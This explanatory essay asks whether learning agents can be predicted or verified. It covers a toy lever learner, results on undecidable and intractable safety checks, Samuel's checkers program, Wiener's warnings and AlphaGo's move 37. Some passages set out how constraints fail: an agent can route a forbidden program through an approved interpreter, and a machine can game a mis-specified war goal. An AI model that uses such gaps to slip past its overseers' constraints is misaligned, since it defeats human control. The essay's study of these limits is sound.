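# Why a learning agent cannot be fully predicted, and whether constraining it restores control

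## The argument that a learning agent cannot be fully predicted

A learning agent is a system, usually a computer program, that acts, observes the results, and changes how it acts next time. Examples include a lift controller that adjusts to traffic in an office tower and a program that gets better at a board game by playing it. Engineers build such systems for tasks where they cannot write out the right action for every situation in advance. As a result, they do not fully know what the finished system will do.

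One argument holds that any agent that chooses among alternatives and learns from the results will do things its designer did not foresee, unless the designer restricts it to a set of states small enough to examine. The claim matters to engineers who have to vouch for a machine, and to lawyers and philosophers who ask who is responsible for its mistakes. People disagree about whether a machine restricted this tightly would still be useful.

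### Terms

A *state* is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it does next. For a learning agent, this includes what it has learned. The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in, and the *reachable states* are those it could get into from its starting point, across all the inputs it might receive. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A *learning rule* is the fixed procedure that changes the policy based on outcomes. A *bounded designer* is a person or team that, like every real designer, has limited time, computing power and knowledge of the world in which the agent will act.

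The designer writes the learning rule, but the agent's policy depends on both that rule and what happens to the agent afterwards. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) treats this as the distinguishing feature of the new machines, whose rules of action are no longer fixed in production because the machine can change them while it works.

### The argument in five steps

1. The agent chooses. In at least some situations more than one action is open to it.
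2. The outcomes of its actions change how it chooses later.
3. Those outcomes come from a world that the designer cannot list in advance.
4. The designer is bounded.
5. So the agent will take some actions that the designer did not foresee, unless its reachable states are few enough to examine.

Choosing and learning nearly define a learning agent, so a designer can avoid them only by building something else. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) contrasted an agent that follows a table it cannot modify with one that can rewrite the whole table. They held that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even for the self-rewriting agent, whereas Matthias had concluded that nobody could justly bear that responsibility. Both positions are compatible with the five steps, which concern what a designer can know rather than moral responsibility.

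One reply is to let the agent learn before deployment and then freeze it. But a frozen agent can't adapt to changing conditions, as Matthias's example of a lift system shows. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, idle lifts should wait there, and they should stop doing so when it ends. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues more broadly that open, complex environments limit what any agent can learn about them beforehand, so some learning in operation will be necessary. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that an agent much smaller than its world may be unable to store the best fixed policy, and should keep adjusting an approximate one. Freezing an agent remains possible, but these are reasons to think it makes the agent worse at its job.

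The claim about the world is strong wherever other people and programs respond to the agent, but weak for a sealed machine with a few moving parts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that adaptive parties who interact keep producing situations that nobody could have anticipated from an earlier snapshot, and that people may change their behaviour because they expect a system to predict it. Even excellent records from before the agent arrived would not cover the world with the agent in it.

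A toy model in a forum post, *more on predicting agents*, shows how a designer's own limits restrict prediction. An agent acts according to a polynomial of degree *k*, and an observer tries to predict it with polynomials of degree up to *j*. If *j* is larger than *k*, the observer can in principle get every case right. If *j* is smaller, the observer will usually get some cases wrong, however long the observation lasts. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) reaches a related result for a decision maker with limited memory. If the complexity of the world grows at least as fast as that memory, the decision maker ends up ignoring almost all the states the world could be in, under any method of updating. This result concerns learning which state the world is in, so it applies only by analogy to a designer trying to imagine an agent's future situations.

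The fifth step goes slightly further than the other four justify. An agent with billions of states might do the same harmless thing in all of them, and a designer who had examined none could still predict its actions correctly. Strictly, it follows only that the designer cannot be *sure* of having foreseen everything. The designer also does not have to examine states one at a time, since a single proof can cover all of them. A machine small enough to work through by hand shows both points.

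### Two levers and fifty rounds

Suppose a machine has a left lever and a right lever, and each pull either succeeds or fails. A deterministic learner pulls whichever lever has had the higher success rate so far. It treats an untried lever as having a rate of one half, and it pulls the left lever when the rates are equal.

The designer knows the learner will pull the left lever first because the rates are equal. If that pull succeeds, the left lever's rate is 1 and the learner stays with it. If it fails, the rate is 0 and the learner tries the right lever. If the right lever also fails, the rates are equal again and the learner returns to the left. From the second round on, the designer can only say which lever the learner will pull given the results of earlier pulls.

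Over 50 rounds there are 2^50 possible sequences of successes and failures, about 1.1 × 10^15. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need some 36 years to get through them. But the learner does not store sequences. It stores four numbers, the successes and failures of each lever, and after 50 rounds these add up to 50. The number of ways to split 50 into four counts is

(53 × 52 × 51) / 6 = 23,426

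so the learner is then in one of at most 23,426 states. (Some of these never arise. The first pull always goes left, for instance, so no reachable state has an untried left lever.) Taking every round from the start to the fiftieth together gives at most 316,251 states, and a laptop can tabulate the learner's choice in all of them.

With that table, the designer knows what the learner will do in every possible state, but not which state it will be in, because that depends on fifty outcomes that have not happened yet. A deterministic learning rule therefore does not make an agent predictable. It guarantees that the same history always leads to the same action, but the designer does not yet have the history. Randomness inside the agent makes no essential difference either. Franco and Gershenson (2026) note in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that one can always rewrite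 an agent that uses chance as a deterministic agent that reads its random bits as an extra input. The lever learner's successes and failures play the same role as those bits, because they are data the designer does not have, fed to a rule the designer knows.

The table is small because the learner discards so much information. A learner that kept its results in order, perhaps to give recent ones more weight, could need a separate state for each of the 1.1 × 10^15 sequences. The table would then be too large to build, even with the same task and levers.

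If the machine also has a third lever that does harm, the learner will try it as soon as the rates for the other two drop below one half, because the rule above counts an untried lever as one half. The designer could search the table for every route to that pull, or could remove the lever. Removing it guarantees, without any need to consult the table, that the learner cannot pull it, whatever the outcomes and however many states the learner has. It does not help the designer predict whether the next pull will be left or right.

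### What "predictable" can mean

*Exact prediction* means saying in advance which action the agent will take. Anyone can do this for the lever learner in the first round, but after that only someone who has followed the outcomes up to that point can do it.

*Statistical prediction* means predicting how often something will happen over many runs. Suppose the left lever succeeds four times in five and the right lever one time in five. In 4% of runs (0.2 × 0.2), the left lever fails on the first pull and the right lever succeeds on the second. From then on, the left lever's observed success rate stays at 0 and the right lever's stays above 0, so the learner pulls the worse lever forever. The designer can work this out before building anything, and may well choose a better learning rule. But the designer cannot tell from this calculation whether a particular customer's machine will be one of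 those 4 in 100. Matthias made the same distinction for lifts. A manufacturer might prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum and still be unable to foresee that one executive will wait half an hour on the 34th floor. He added that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, there is no guarantee that any particular lift will not make an error.

Statistical predictions also differ in how detailed they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so their owners can avoid using them in those conditions. Two others are less useful because no simple formula captures the pattern of their failures, if there is one.

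*Outcome prediction* means predicting the result an agent will bring about without knowing its actions. If both levers succeed four times in five, the designer can expect about 40 successes in 50 rounds without knowing which lever the agent will pull in any of them. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which otherwise stresses the limits of prediction, compares this to ordinary physics, where people can predict how a process will end without tracking individual atoms.

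A *guarantee* is knowledge that the agent will never do a certain thing, whatever else it does. It requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do. "Never pull the third lever" is a specification, but "Do no harm" becomes one only after somebody settles which actions count as harm. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini observe that one would want a robot's manual to promise certain behaviour under normal conditions, but they doubt that the makers of learning robots can always promise it.

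### Impossible, too costly or too late

A designer may fail to predict an agent for different reasons, and these have different remedies. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts known limits by mechanism. In this scheme, limits of deduction concern questions that no proof or procedure can settle. Limits of induction arise because finite experience leaves too many possibilities open. Intractability means that an answer exists but finding it takes more memory or computing power than anyone has.

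Only the inductive limit applies to the lever learner. Its designer could predict its behavior fully if they knew the outcomes in advance, but a faster computer would not help. Deductive limits arise for agents that have no cap on memory or running time. Whether such an agent will ever take a given harmful action is in general *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

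Real machines have limits, and the difficulty in predicting them is the amount of computation it takes. Franco and Gershenson model an agent as a language model (a program trained to continue text) that repeatedly has a computer run tools and adds each result to a list, its context. They limit the length of the context, the size of the values in it and the running time of the tools. The number of possible contexts is then finite, so a run must either stop or repeat itself. Simulation will therefore show whether the run is safe, provided somebody can recognise a dangerous request on sight. Removing any one of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

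But the simulation can be very long. With a context of *L* entries and values from 0 to *B*, a checker who only observes the agent's choices may need at least (*B* + 1)^*L* + *L* − 1 observations. For ten entries of one digit each, that is 10,000,000,009. In the worst case, the problem is still hard for a checker who has the agent's full description. It is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar argument, using an eight-by-eight chessboard as an example of something finite but intractable.

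Both results are about the worst case. Franco and Gershenson built the agent in their observation bound to pass through every possible context in turn, and the chessboard paper notes that some specifications are tractable. A designer who has removed the third lever has an easy specification to check. The hardness results show that no checker will be fast for all agents and all specifications, but they don't rule out fast checks for designers who choose an agent and a specification that suit each other.

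An analysis can be feasible and still finish too late to be useful, as when it takes a week and the agent acts within a second. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that people might not understand how a machine had worked until long after it had finished its task. Matthias gives the example of a control system for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building, which nobody can supervise in real time because it runs too fast and involves too many variables.

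### What a designer can constrain

A *constraint* is a restriction that removes some of an agent's reachable states. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as the ability to influence a system so that it reaches a desired subset of states. They list the law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, as one of the limits on control. Under this law, a controller's complexity limits how much it can reduce the variety of a system's behavior. A designer who cannot build a controller as complex as the agent can still reduce the number of states the agent can reach. The designer can apply such constraints in four places.

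One constraint is to limit the learner's memory, which also reduces how much it learns. If the lever learner remembers only the latest result of each lever, it has nine possible states, since each of the two levers is untried, last succeeded or last failed. If the designer instead freezes its counts after round 50, it will pull the same lever from then on, and anyone who reads the counts can tell which one.

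Removing the third lever restricts the agent's actions. A designer can also leave the lever in place and add a *shield*, a separate component that blocks any action that would make a forbidden state unavoidable. Such restrictions hold only if no permitted action can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools achieves little once it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass a forbidden program to it as data.

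Inputs are what the agent observes. If a designer trains the lever learner on a recording of fifty outcomes, the designer can compute every pull beforehand, but the learner can learn only what is on the recording. Surroundings are what the agent's actions can affect. If the designer disconnects the third lever from the thing it would damage, the learner can pull it any number of times without causing that damage.

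Eight cases put these distinctions to the test.

| Case | Bears mainly on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener | Prediction | Does a programmer who wrote the whole learning rule know how the program will play? |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Prediction | Can people foresee the result of a game when they cannot foresee the moves? |
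| Learning agents that play or trade against one another | Prediction | What can a designer still predict when the surroundings learn too? |
| The halting problem applied to AI containment | Prediction | Which questions about an agent can no general procedure answer, and do they matter for machines with limits? |
| Asimov's three laws of robotics | Constraint on actions | Can a rule in ordinary words serve as a specification? |
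| Aircraft collision avoidance and shielded learning | Constraint on memory and actions | Can designers examine every state that matters, and does the machine stay useful? |
| Language models and the rules written for them | Constraint on actions and inputs | Do written rules give a guarantee, or only better statistics? |
| The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 | Constraint on surroundings | Does a barrier around agents hold against actions that nobody foresaw? |

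## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

In a memoir of 1842, Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to all machines, her claim seems to rule out an agent that does things its designer did not foresee.

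In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry and took risks. For example, he might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit matched the voltage at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on a fallacy he thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to, that anyone who knows a fact thereby knows all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules lead to.

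Turing expected his critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. That objection matters to the question of whether machines can originate anything, but not to a designer who has to vouch for the machine, because the designer failed to foresee the result either way.

Enough calculation removes this kind of surprise. Turing illustrated this with a wheel that clicks round through three positions, a lever that can stop it, and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. Anyone who has the machine's table of states, its starting position and the sequence of lever settings can work out everything it will do. The same is true in principle of a digital computer, but nobody could write out the table for the machine then running at Manchester, which by Turing's estimate had about 2^165,000 possible states.

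### How a machine's rules can change

Turing suggested that people might program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. One method of educating it would use punishment signals, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals, which would make it more likely to.

Turing saw that a learning machine looks paradoxical, because its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history, which seems to leave nothing for learning to change. He answered that learning leaves those rules fixed and changes only lesser, temporary ones. He left readers to draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it sets out how legislators make and repeal ordinary laws but doesn't change when they do. The parallel is loose, since legislators can amend the Constitution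 too. The learning rule corresponds to the Constitution, and the policy to the ordinary laws. For the lever learner, "pull the lever with the higher success rate" is permanent, whereas "pull the left lever" may last only until the next failure.

Turing concluded that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. A schoolteacher can likewise predict roughly how a pupil will do in an exam without knowing anything about the pupil's neurons. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers want a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and struggle to get one. He also observed that learned processes do not give completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

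### How the checkers program worked

Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, spent years of his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he chose the game because its rules are simple and nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that following every path to the end of the game would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

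Samuel's program looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on, normally for at least three moves. It looked further along any line where a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. It never looked more than twenty moves ahead. A move usually took about 30 seconds on the IBM 704 computer Samuel used.

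The program scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +9 and −3, and another allows replies that lead to +2 and +1. The first move could lead to the highest score, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −3. The program therefore picks the second move, which is worth at least +1.

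Each score was a weighted sum of features of the board. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, which counted a king as three and an ordinary piece as two. Another was mobility, the number of squares a player's pieces could move to. Changing the weights could change which position the program chose. In an example with invented numbers, piece advantage has a weight of 4 and mobility advantage has a weight of *w*. In position A, the program is one piece ahead but two squares behind in mobility, so the score is 4 − 2*w*. In position B, the pieces are level and the program is one square ahead, so the score is *w*. If *w* is 1, A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the program chooses A. If *w* is 2, A scores 0 and B scores 2, so it chooses B. The choice switches from A to B when *w* passes 4/3.

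Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, which he called rote learning, the program saved the positions it encountered during play along with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program had in effect searched six moves ahead. Saving the new score could let later searches reach further still.

The second kind, generalization learning, changed the weights. Looking several moves ahead gave the program a better estimate of the current position than the weighted sum alone. Where the two scores differed, the program adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. It could also replace a feature that contributed little, but it could not invent a new one and had to choose from a list that people had drawn up.

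The program learned from games against people and from games against itself, which Samuel found especially useful early on. It could also work through published games, picking a move at each point and comparing its choice with the one in the book.

### How well it played

After 8 or 10 hours of playing time, the program could play better checkers than Samuel. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features. He had not told it how much each feature should count, or even whether each one was good or bad, because he did not know.

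Beating Samuel did not require strong play, since he described himself in a later paper as not a very good player. The program won one game in a 1963 match against a capable opponent, and people exaggerated that result over the years until some claimed that checkers had been "solved". Samuel reported more modest results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail and drew one hurried game against it over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat more recent versions twice.

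Rote learning was slow but kept improving, and it helped most in the opening and the endgame. Generalization learning was faster and surprisingly good in the middle of the game, but it soon levelled off, which Samuel traced to the list of features. By 1967 the program used 27 features, and he reported no progress on getting the machine to generate its own. He consulted some of the best players in the world, but they could not explain what they knew in terms he could use.

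The fixed list constrained what the program could learn, which limited how well it could play. Samuel still could not foresee the program's moves, because even a short list allows a huge number of different weightings.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had this kind of program in mind when he published his warning about automation in *Science* in May 1960. He rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought many people dismissed the dangers because they inferred from this assumption that people could always interfere with a machine.

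Wiener's evidence came from games. A simple machine uses fixed weights, and its opponents find its play rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time to work out which weighting would best have separated the games it won from those it lost, then plays on with the new weights. Tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that such machines could outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, somewhat longer than Samuel's own figure. He inferred that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, even though the list of factors they consider may be rigid. Both their tactics and the weights behind their strategy could be quite unforeseen.

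Wiener then argued that to control a machine, people must know when to intervene as well as be able to. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. An operator who has a working off switch but does not know what a fast machine is doing has a similar problem. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

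A further worry was that people might give the machine the wrong goal. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, since it could not practice on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

The checkers program is good evidence for Wiener's claim about unforeseen tactics, but much weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. At worst, a strange move lost the program a game, and nobody needed to stop it in time. The factory and the war were thought experiments, which Wiener supported with fables about magic wishes. He was arguing from what a learning program had done in a harmless setting to what one might do in a dangerous one, so his argument depends on whether that difference matters.

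### Samuel's reply

Newspapers picked up Wiener's warning, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a piece excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

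Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on an earlier and calmer essay by Wiener, he accused Wiener of developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and said his fears had proved largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). But he endorsed Wiener's statement in that essay that the danger of machines comes from the human stupidity they embody, not from any will of their own.

### Following from the rules and being foreseen

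Samuel's reply is true of his program if "put in" covers the rules, the list of features and every game the program played. But then it means only that the program's moves have causes. Concluding from this that Samuel knew what the moves would be is the fallacy Turing had described ten years earlier.

Self-play shows the gap most clearly. The lever learner's designer doesn't know the outcomes of its pulls, but a program that plays both sides of the board doesn't depend on any such missing information. Unless something random enters, its starting state and rules determine every game it will play and every weight it will end up with. All of this really was "put in", but finding out what it amounted to required doing the computation. The amount of calculation is the only obstacle to predicting what the program will learn.

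The program does too much calculation for a person to reproduce by hand. By 1967, Samuel's program was using *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines of play that one side would never allow. He calculated that with perfect pruning, the program could look about ten moves ahead by examining 66,000 positions, which took it around five minutes. A person scoring one position a second without stopping would need more than 18 hours to work out that single move. They would also need the current weights. In the example with positions A and B, someone who knew only the formula could not tell which position the program scores higher, because that depends on whether *w* has passed 4/3, and *w* depends on all the games so far.

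Samuel's papers describe consequences he had not anticipated. With two kings against one, practically every position is winning, so a program that has stored the scores of these positions rates practically every move as winning and may never finish the game. He fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move it was carried back from a future position, so that the program chose quick wins and slow defeats. Several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not properly allowed for this. In 1967 he explained that he could not test his rules of thumb one at a time because there were too many and they affected one another. He had to change several things at once, run the program, and judge from incomplete tests whether it had improved.

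Wiener was right about foresight but less careful about control. Samuel could not predict which move the program would make, but he knew that every move would be legal and that the program would stop looking ahead after twenty moves. He also knew it would try to gain pieces, because he had set the sign of the feature for piece advantage and the program could not reverse it. He could change the limits on the search by hand at any time. A designer can therefore have guarantees without exact prediction, and Wiener conflated the two when he wrote of escaping "completely effective control". The guarantees were easy to obtain because the program could only choose among legal moves in a board game.

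The reply about intentions also misses part of Wiener's point. Wiener used the old stories about genies because the magic in them is literal-minded and grants exactly what people ask for. A machine that does only what its rules imply is literal-minded in the same way. Samuel's 1959 paper notes that if the programmer reverses the sign of the piece advantage, the program will play "give-away" checkers, and learning will make it better at losing its pieces. The program's play still follows from what the programmer put in, but it is the opposite of what the programmer wanted. The programmer would notice this within a game of checkers, but a similar mistake in a bottle factory might go unnoticed for six months.

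### The solution of checkers

Wiener thought perfect play in checkers was out of reach. He wrote that a player who tried to choose the best move against the best reply, and so on to the end, would have "taken upon himself an impossible task". In 2007 Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues at the University of Alberta finished a computation that achieved perfect play. Their paper, *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

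Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. This is far fewer than Samuel's 10^40 choices of move because many sequences of moves lead to the same position, just as the lever learner's 2^50 histories lead to only 23,426 states. A computer that checked a million positions a second would still need nearly 16 million years to go through them all.

The team worked backward from the end of the game and forward from the opening. They computed the correct result for positions with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion solved positions. They then searched forward from the opening until each line reached the database. They could ignore any line that could not affect the answer. For instance, one reply that holds the draw is enough to show that a move is no better than a draw, so the other replies don't need to be searched. As a result,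 they needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions. Even counting the database, the proof covered fewer than one position in three million. The university's press release, *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), misleadingly described the team as "sifting through 500 billion billion" positions. Chang reported at the time that computing the right move in every position was still impractical. The team could skip most positions because the game's structure let them rule out whole regions at once.

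The checkers project began in 1989 with the aim of beating the world champion. Schaeffer (2007) later called the attempt to solve the game naïve, given its size and the computers of the day. By 1996 the team had finished the eight-piece database, but they stopped because the rest still looked too hard. When they resumed in 2001, faster machines repeated those seven years of computation in a month. They completed the ten-piece database in 2005 and the proof in April 2007.

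By 1996 the checkers program Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but its designers took another eleven years to prove that it would not lose. Wiener had warned about this kind of delay, but it did no harm here because nobody had to rely on the proof in the meantime.

Schaeffer and colleagues *weakly* solved checkers, which means they have a strategy that guarantees Chinook will not lose from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. They do not have the correct result for every position, and if the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. Wiener had anticipated something like this when he doubted that the perfect strategy would be the best one against an opponent with limitations. The proof also does not predict how any particular game will go, since the opponent is free to choose its moves.

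Even this guarantee is subject to Samuel's exception for malfunctions, because it depends on a computation that could have gone wrong. Schaeffer told Chang that the proof was computational, not a formal mathematical one. Bugs or errors in moving data could have corrupted the results, so the team checked them for consistency, and others have independently verified parts of the computation.

Solving checkers does not make it possible to predict a program that learns the game. The program's state includes its weights as well as the board, and the solution covers only the game. If each of the 27 features in Samuel's 1967 program could take just ten different weights, there would be 10^27 possible weightings, two million times the number of positions in checkers.

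But a designer can use the solution to check the learner's moves. With ten or fewer pieces on the board, the database gives the correct result of every position, so a simple program could look up each move that Samuel's learner proposed and reject any that turned a draw into a loss. The designer would not need to know the learner's weights or predict its move. This works because the rules of checkers determine every position that can arise. As Wiener pointed out, war and business competition have no complete theory of this kind.

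## AlphaGo and the claim that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the professional commentators.

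Samuel's checkers program had already shown that programmers can fail to foresee a program's moves. With AlphaGo, people may have been unable to foresee move 37 because the program was better at Go than they were. If so, prediction will get harder as machines improve, however careful their designers are.

### Move 37

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee had several more months of training. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts. Its policy network estimated how likely an expert human was to play each legal move. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it picked the expert's move in 57% of positions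 it had not seen. A value network, trained on games the program had played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations of the game. At each of its own turns in a simulation, it took the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to

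*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Moves that humans favor therefore get early attention, but their bonus shrinks with every visit. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

An example with invented numbers shows how the search can come to favor a strange move. Suppose the bonus is exactly *P* / (1 + *N*) and the search has tried two moves once each. The familiar move has a *P* of 0.5 and an average result of 0.50, so its total is 0.75. The strange move has a *P* of 0.0001 and an average result of 0.55, so its total is barely above 0.55. The search keeps returning to the familiar move until, after nine tries, that move's total has fallen to 0.55 and the strange move's is slightly higher. If the averages stay the same, every later simulation goes through the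 strange move, and the program ends up playing it.

Google DeepMind says move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being used". In a comment reproduced by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui explains that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose it. The figure is a prediction about people and does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move.

DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disputes that the move won the game, since in one expert commentary Lee was ahead for several stretches afterward. Lee also had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods and seemed to stumble for lack of time. Nobody foresaw the move, but if it was not decisive, it is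 weaker evidence that AlphaGo judged the position better than the commentators did.

### What people could have said beforehand

AlphaGo's makers could not have predicted move 37 before the game, because the position had not yet arisen and the only practical way to find the program's choice was to run the search. Predicting the move before training would have been even harder. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that training involved chance, so a second program that learned from the same human games might never have tried such moves against itself or learned their value.

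The makers did know that the move would be legal and that it would be the one the search had tried most. They also had reason to expect that it would help AlphaGo win, though outsiders doubted that AlphaGo would. After studying the games against Fan, Go professionals gave AlphaGo only a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto. If the games were independent, even a 10% chance in each would give AlphaGo only a 1-in-2,200 chance of winning four or more of the five. The professionals had judged an earlier version of the program, which kept improving for months after those games. Its makers could use the Fan games as a baseline for judging its strength. They made a better forecast because they had better evidence about the program, and they didn't need insight into its moves to do so.

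Outsiders' predictions were no better once play had begun. The American Go E-Journal, citing Hassabis, reported that halfway through the second game the commentators could not tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo already estimated that it would probably win.

Move 37 looked less strange a few years later. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to analyze the game. KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first and then the same move. How predictable move 37 was therefore depends on the predictor.

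### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, noticed that fellow writers who tried to extrapolate technology in detail felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not work out what minds greater than their own would do. According to *Vinge's principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes a practical consequence, which is that anyone who designs a more intelligent agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

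The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions is different from knowing nothing about what will happen. Under *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer facing a sufficiently intelligent agent becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. For example, an amateur Go player cannot predict the next move of either AlphaGo or a program that picks legal moves at random, but can be almost sure of losing to AlphaGo and beating the random program.

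An amateur who could always predict AlphaGo's next move could play as well as AlphaGo by making the predicted moves. This is why confidence about its moves falls. Confidence about the outcome rises because the amateur knows the program's goal and how good it is at achieving it. If the amateur is wrong about either, that confidence is misplaced.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the claim about actions into a theorem. His proof, which he circulated in 2019 and published in 2020, works by contradiction:

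1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

How much the proof shows depends on what "accurately" means. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take. The proof therefore refutes only the claim that someone can predict every decision. A person who predicted 99 decisions in 100 would not have to be as smart as the machine, because the one they missed might be the only one that required superior intelligence. Go has many easy cases. For example, when only one move can save a large group of stones, even a weak player can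 predict that AlphaGo will play it.

Yampolskiy partly grants this. He leaves room for outcome prediction, and for statistical prediction that does better than guessing. But he also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which does not follow. As with Samuel's program, nobody needs to predict AlphaGo's next move to know that it will be legal. It may be impossible to guarantee the safety of a machine that acts in the wider world, but showing this would take a different argument. (The paper also cites Rice's theorem, a result about what no procedure can decide about programs in general, but the proof does not use it.)

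### Predicting a decision without being able to make it

It is also doubtful that predicting an agent's decisions requires the ability to make them. A person with a second copy of AlphaGo can give it the same position and read off its move. If the copy uses the same random numbers and calculates in the same order, the prediction will be exact, even if the person has never played Go. In practice the prediction would be less exact. One version described by Silver and colleagues spread its search over 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and small differences in timing could change the order of the simulations.

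Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence, so the example does not remove the contradiction. But the proof would then apply only to people without tools, which leaves out designers, who have them.

However, a copy needs the same inputs as the agent, so a designer can use it to check a move shortly before the agent makes it, but not to predict the agent's behavior years ahead. It also takes about as long as the agent to choose a move, unless it runs on faster hardware. And it produces the move without the reasons for it, so someone who had run a copy of AlphaGo during the second game would have known about move 37 in advance but might still have thought it was a mistake.

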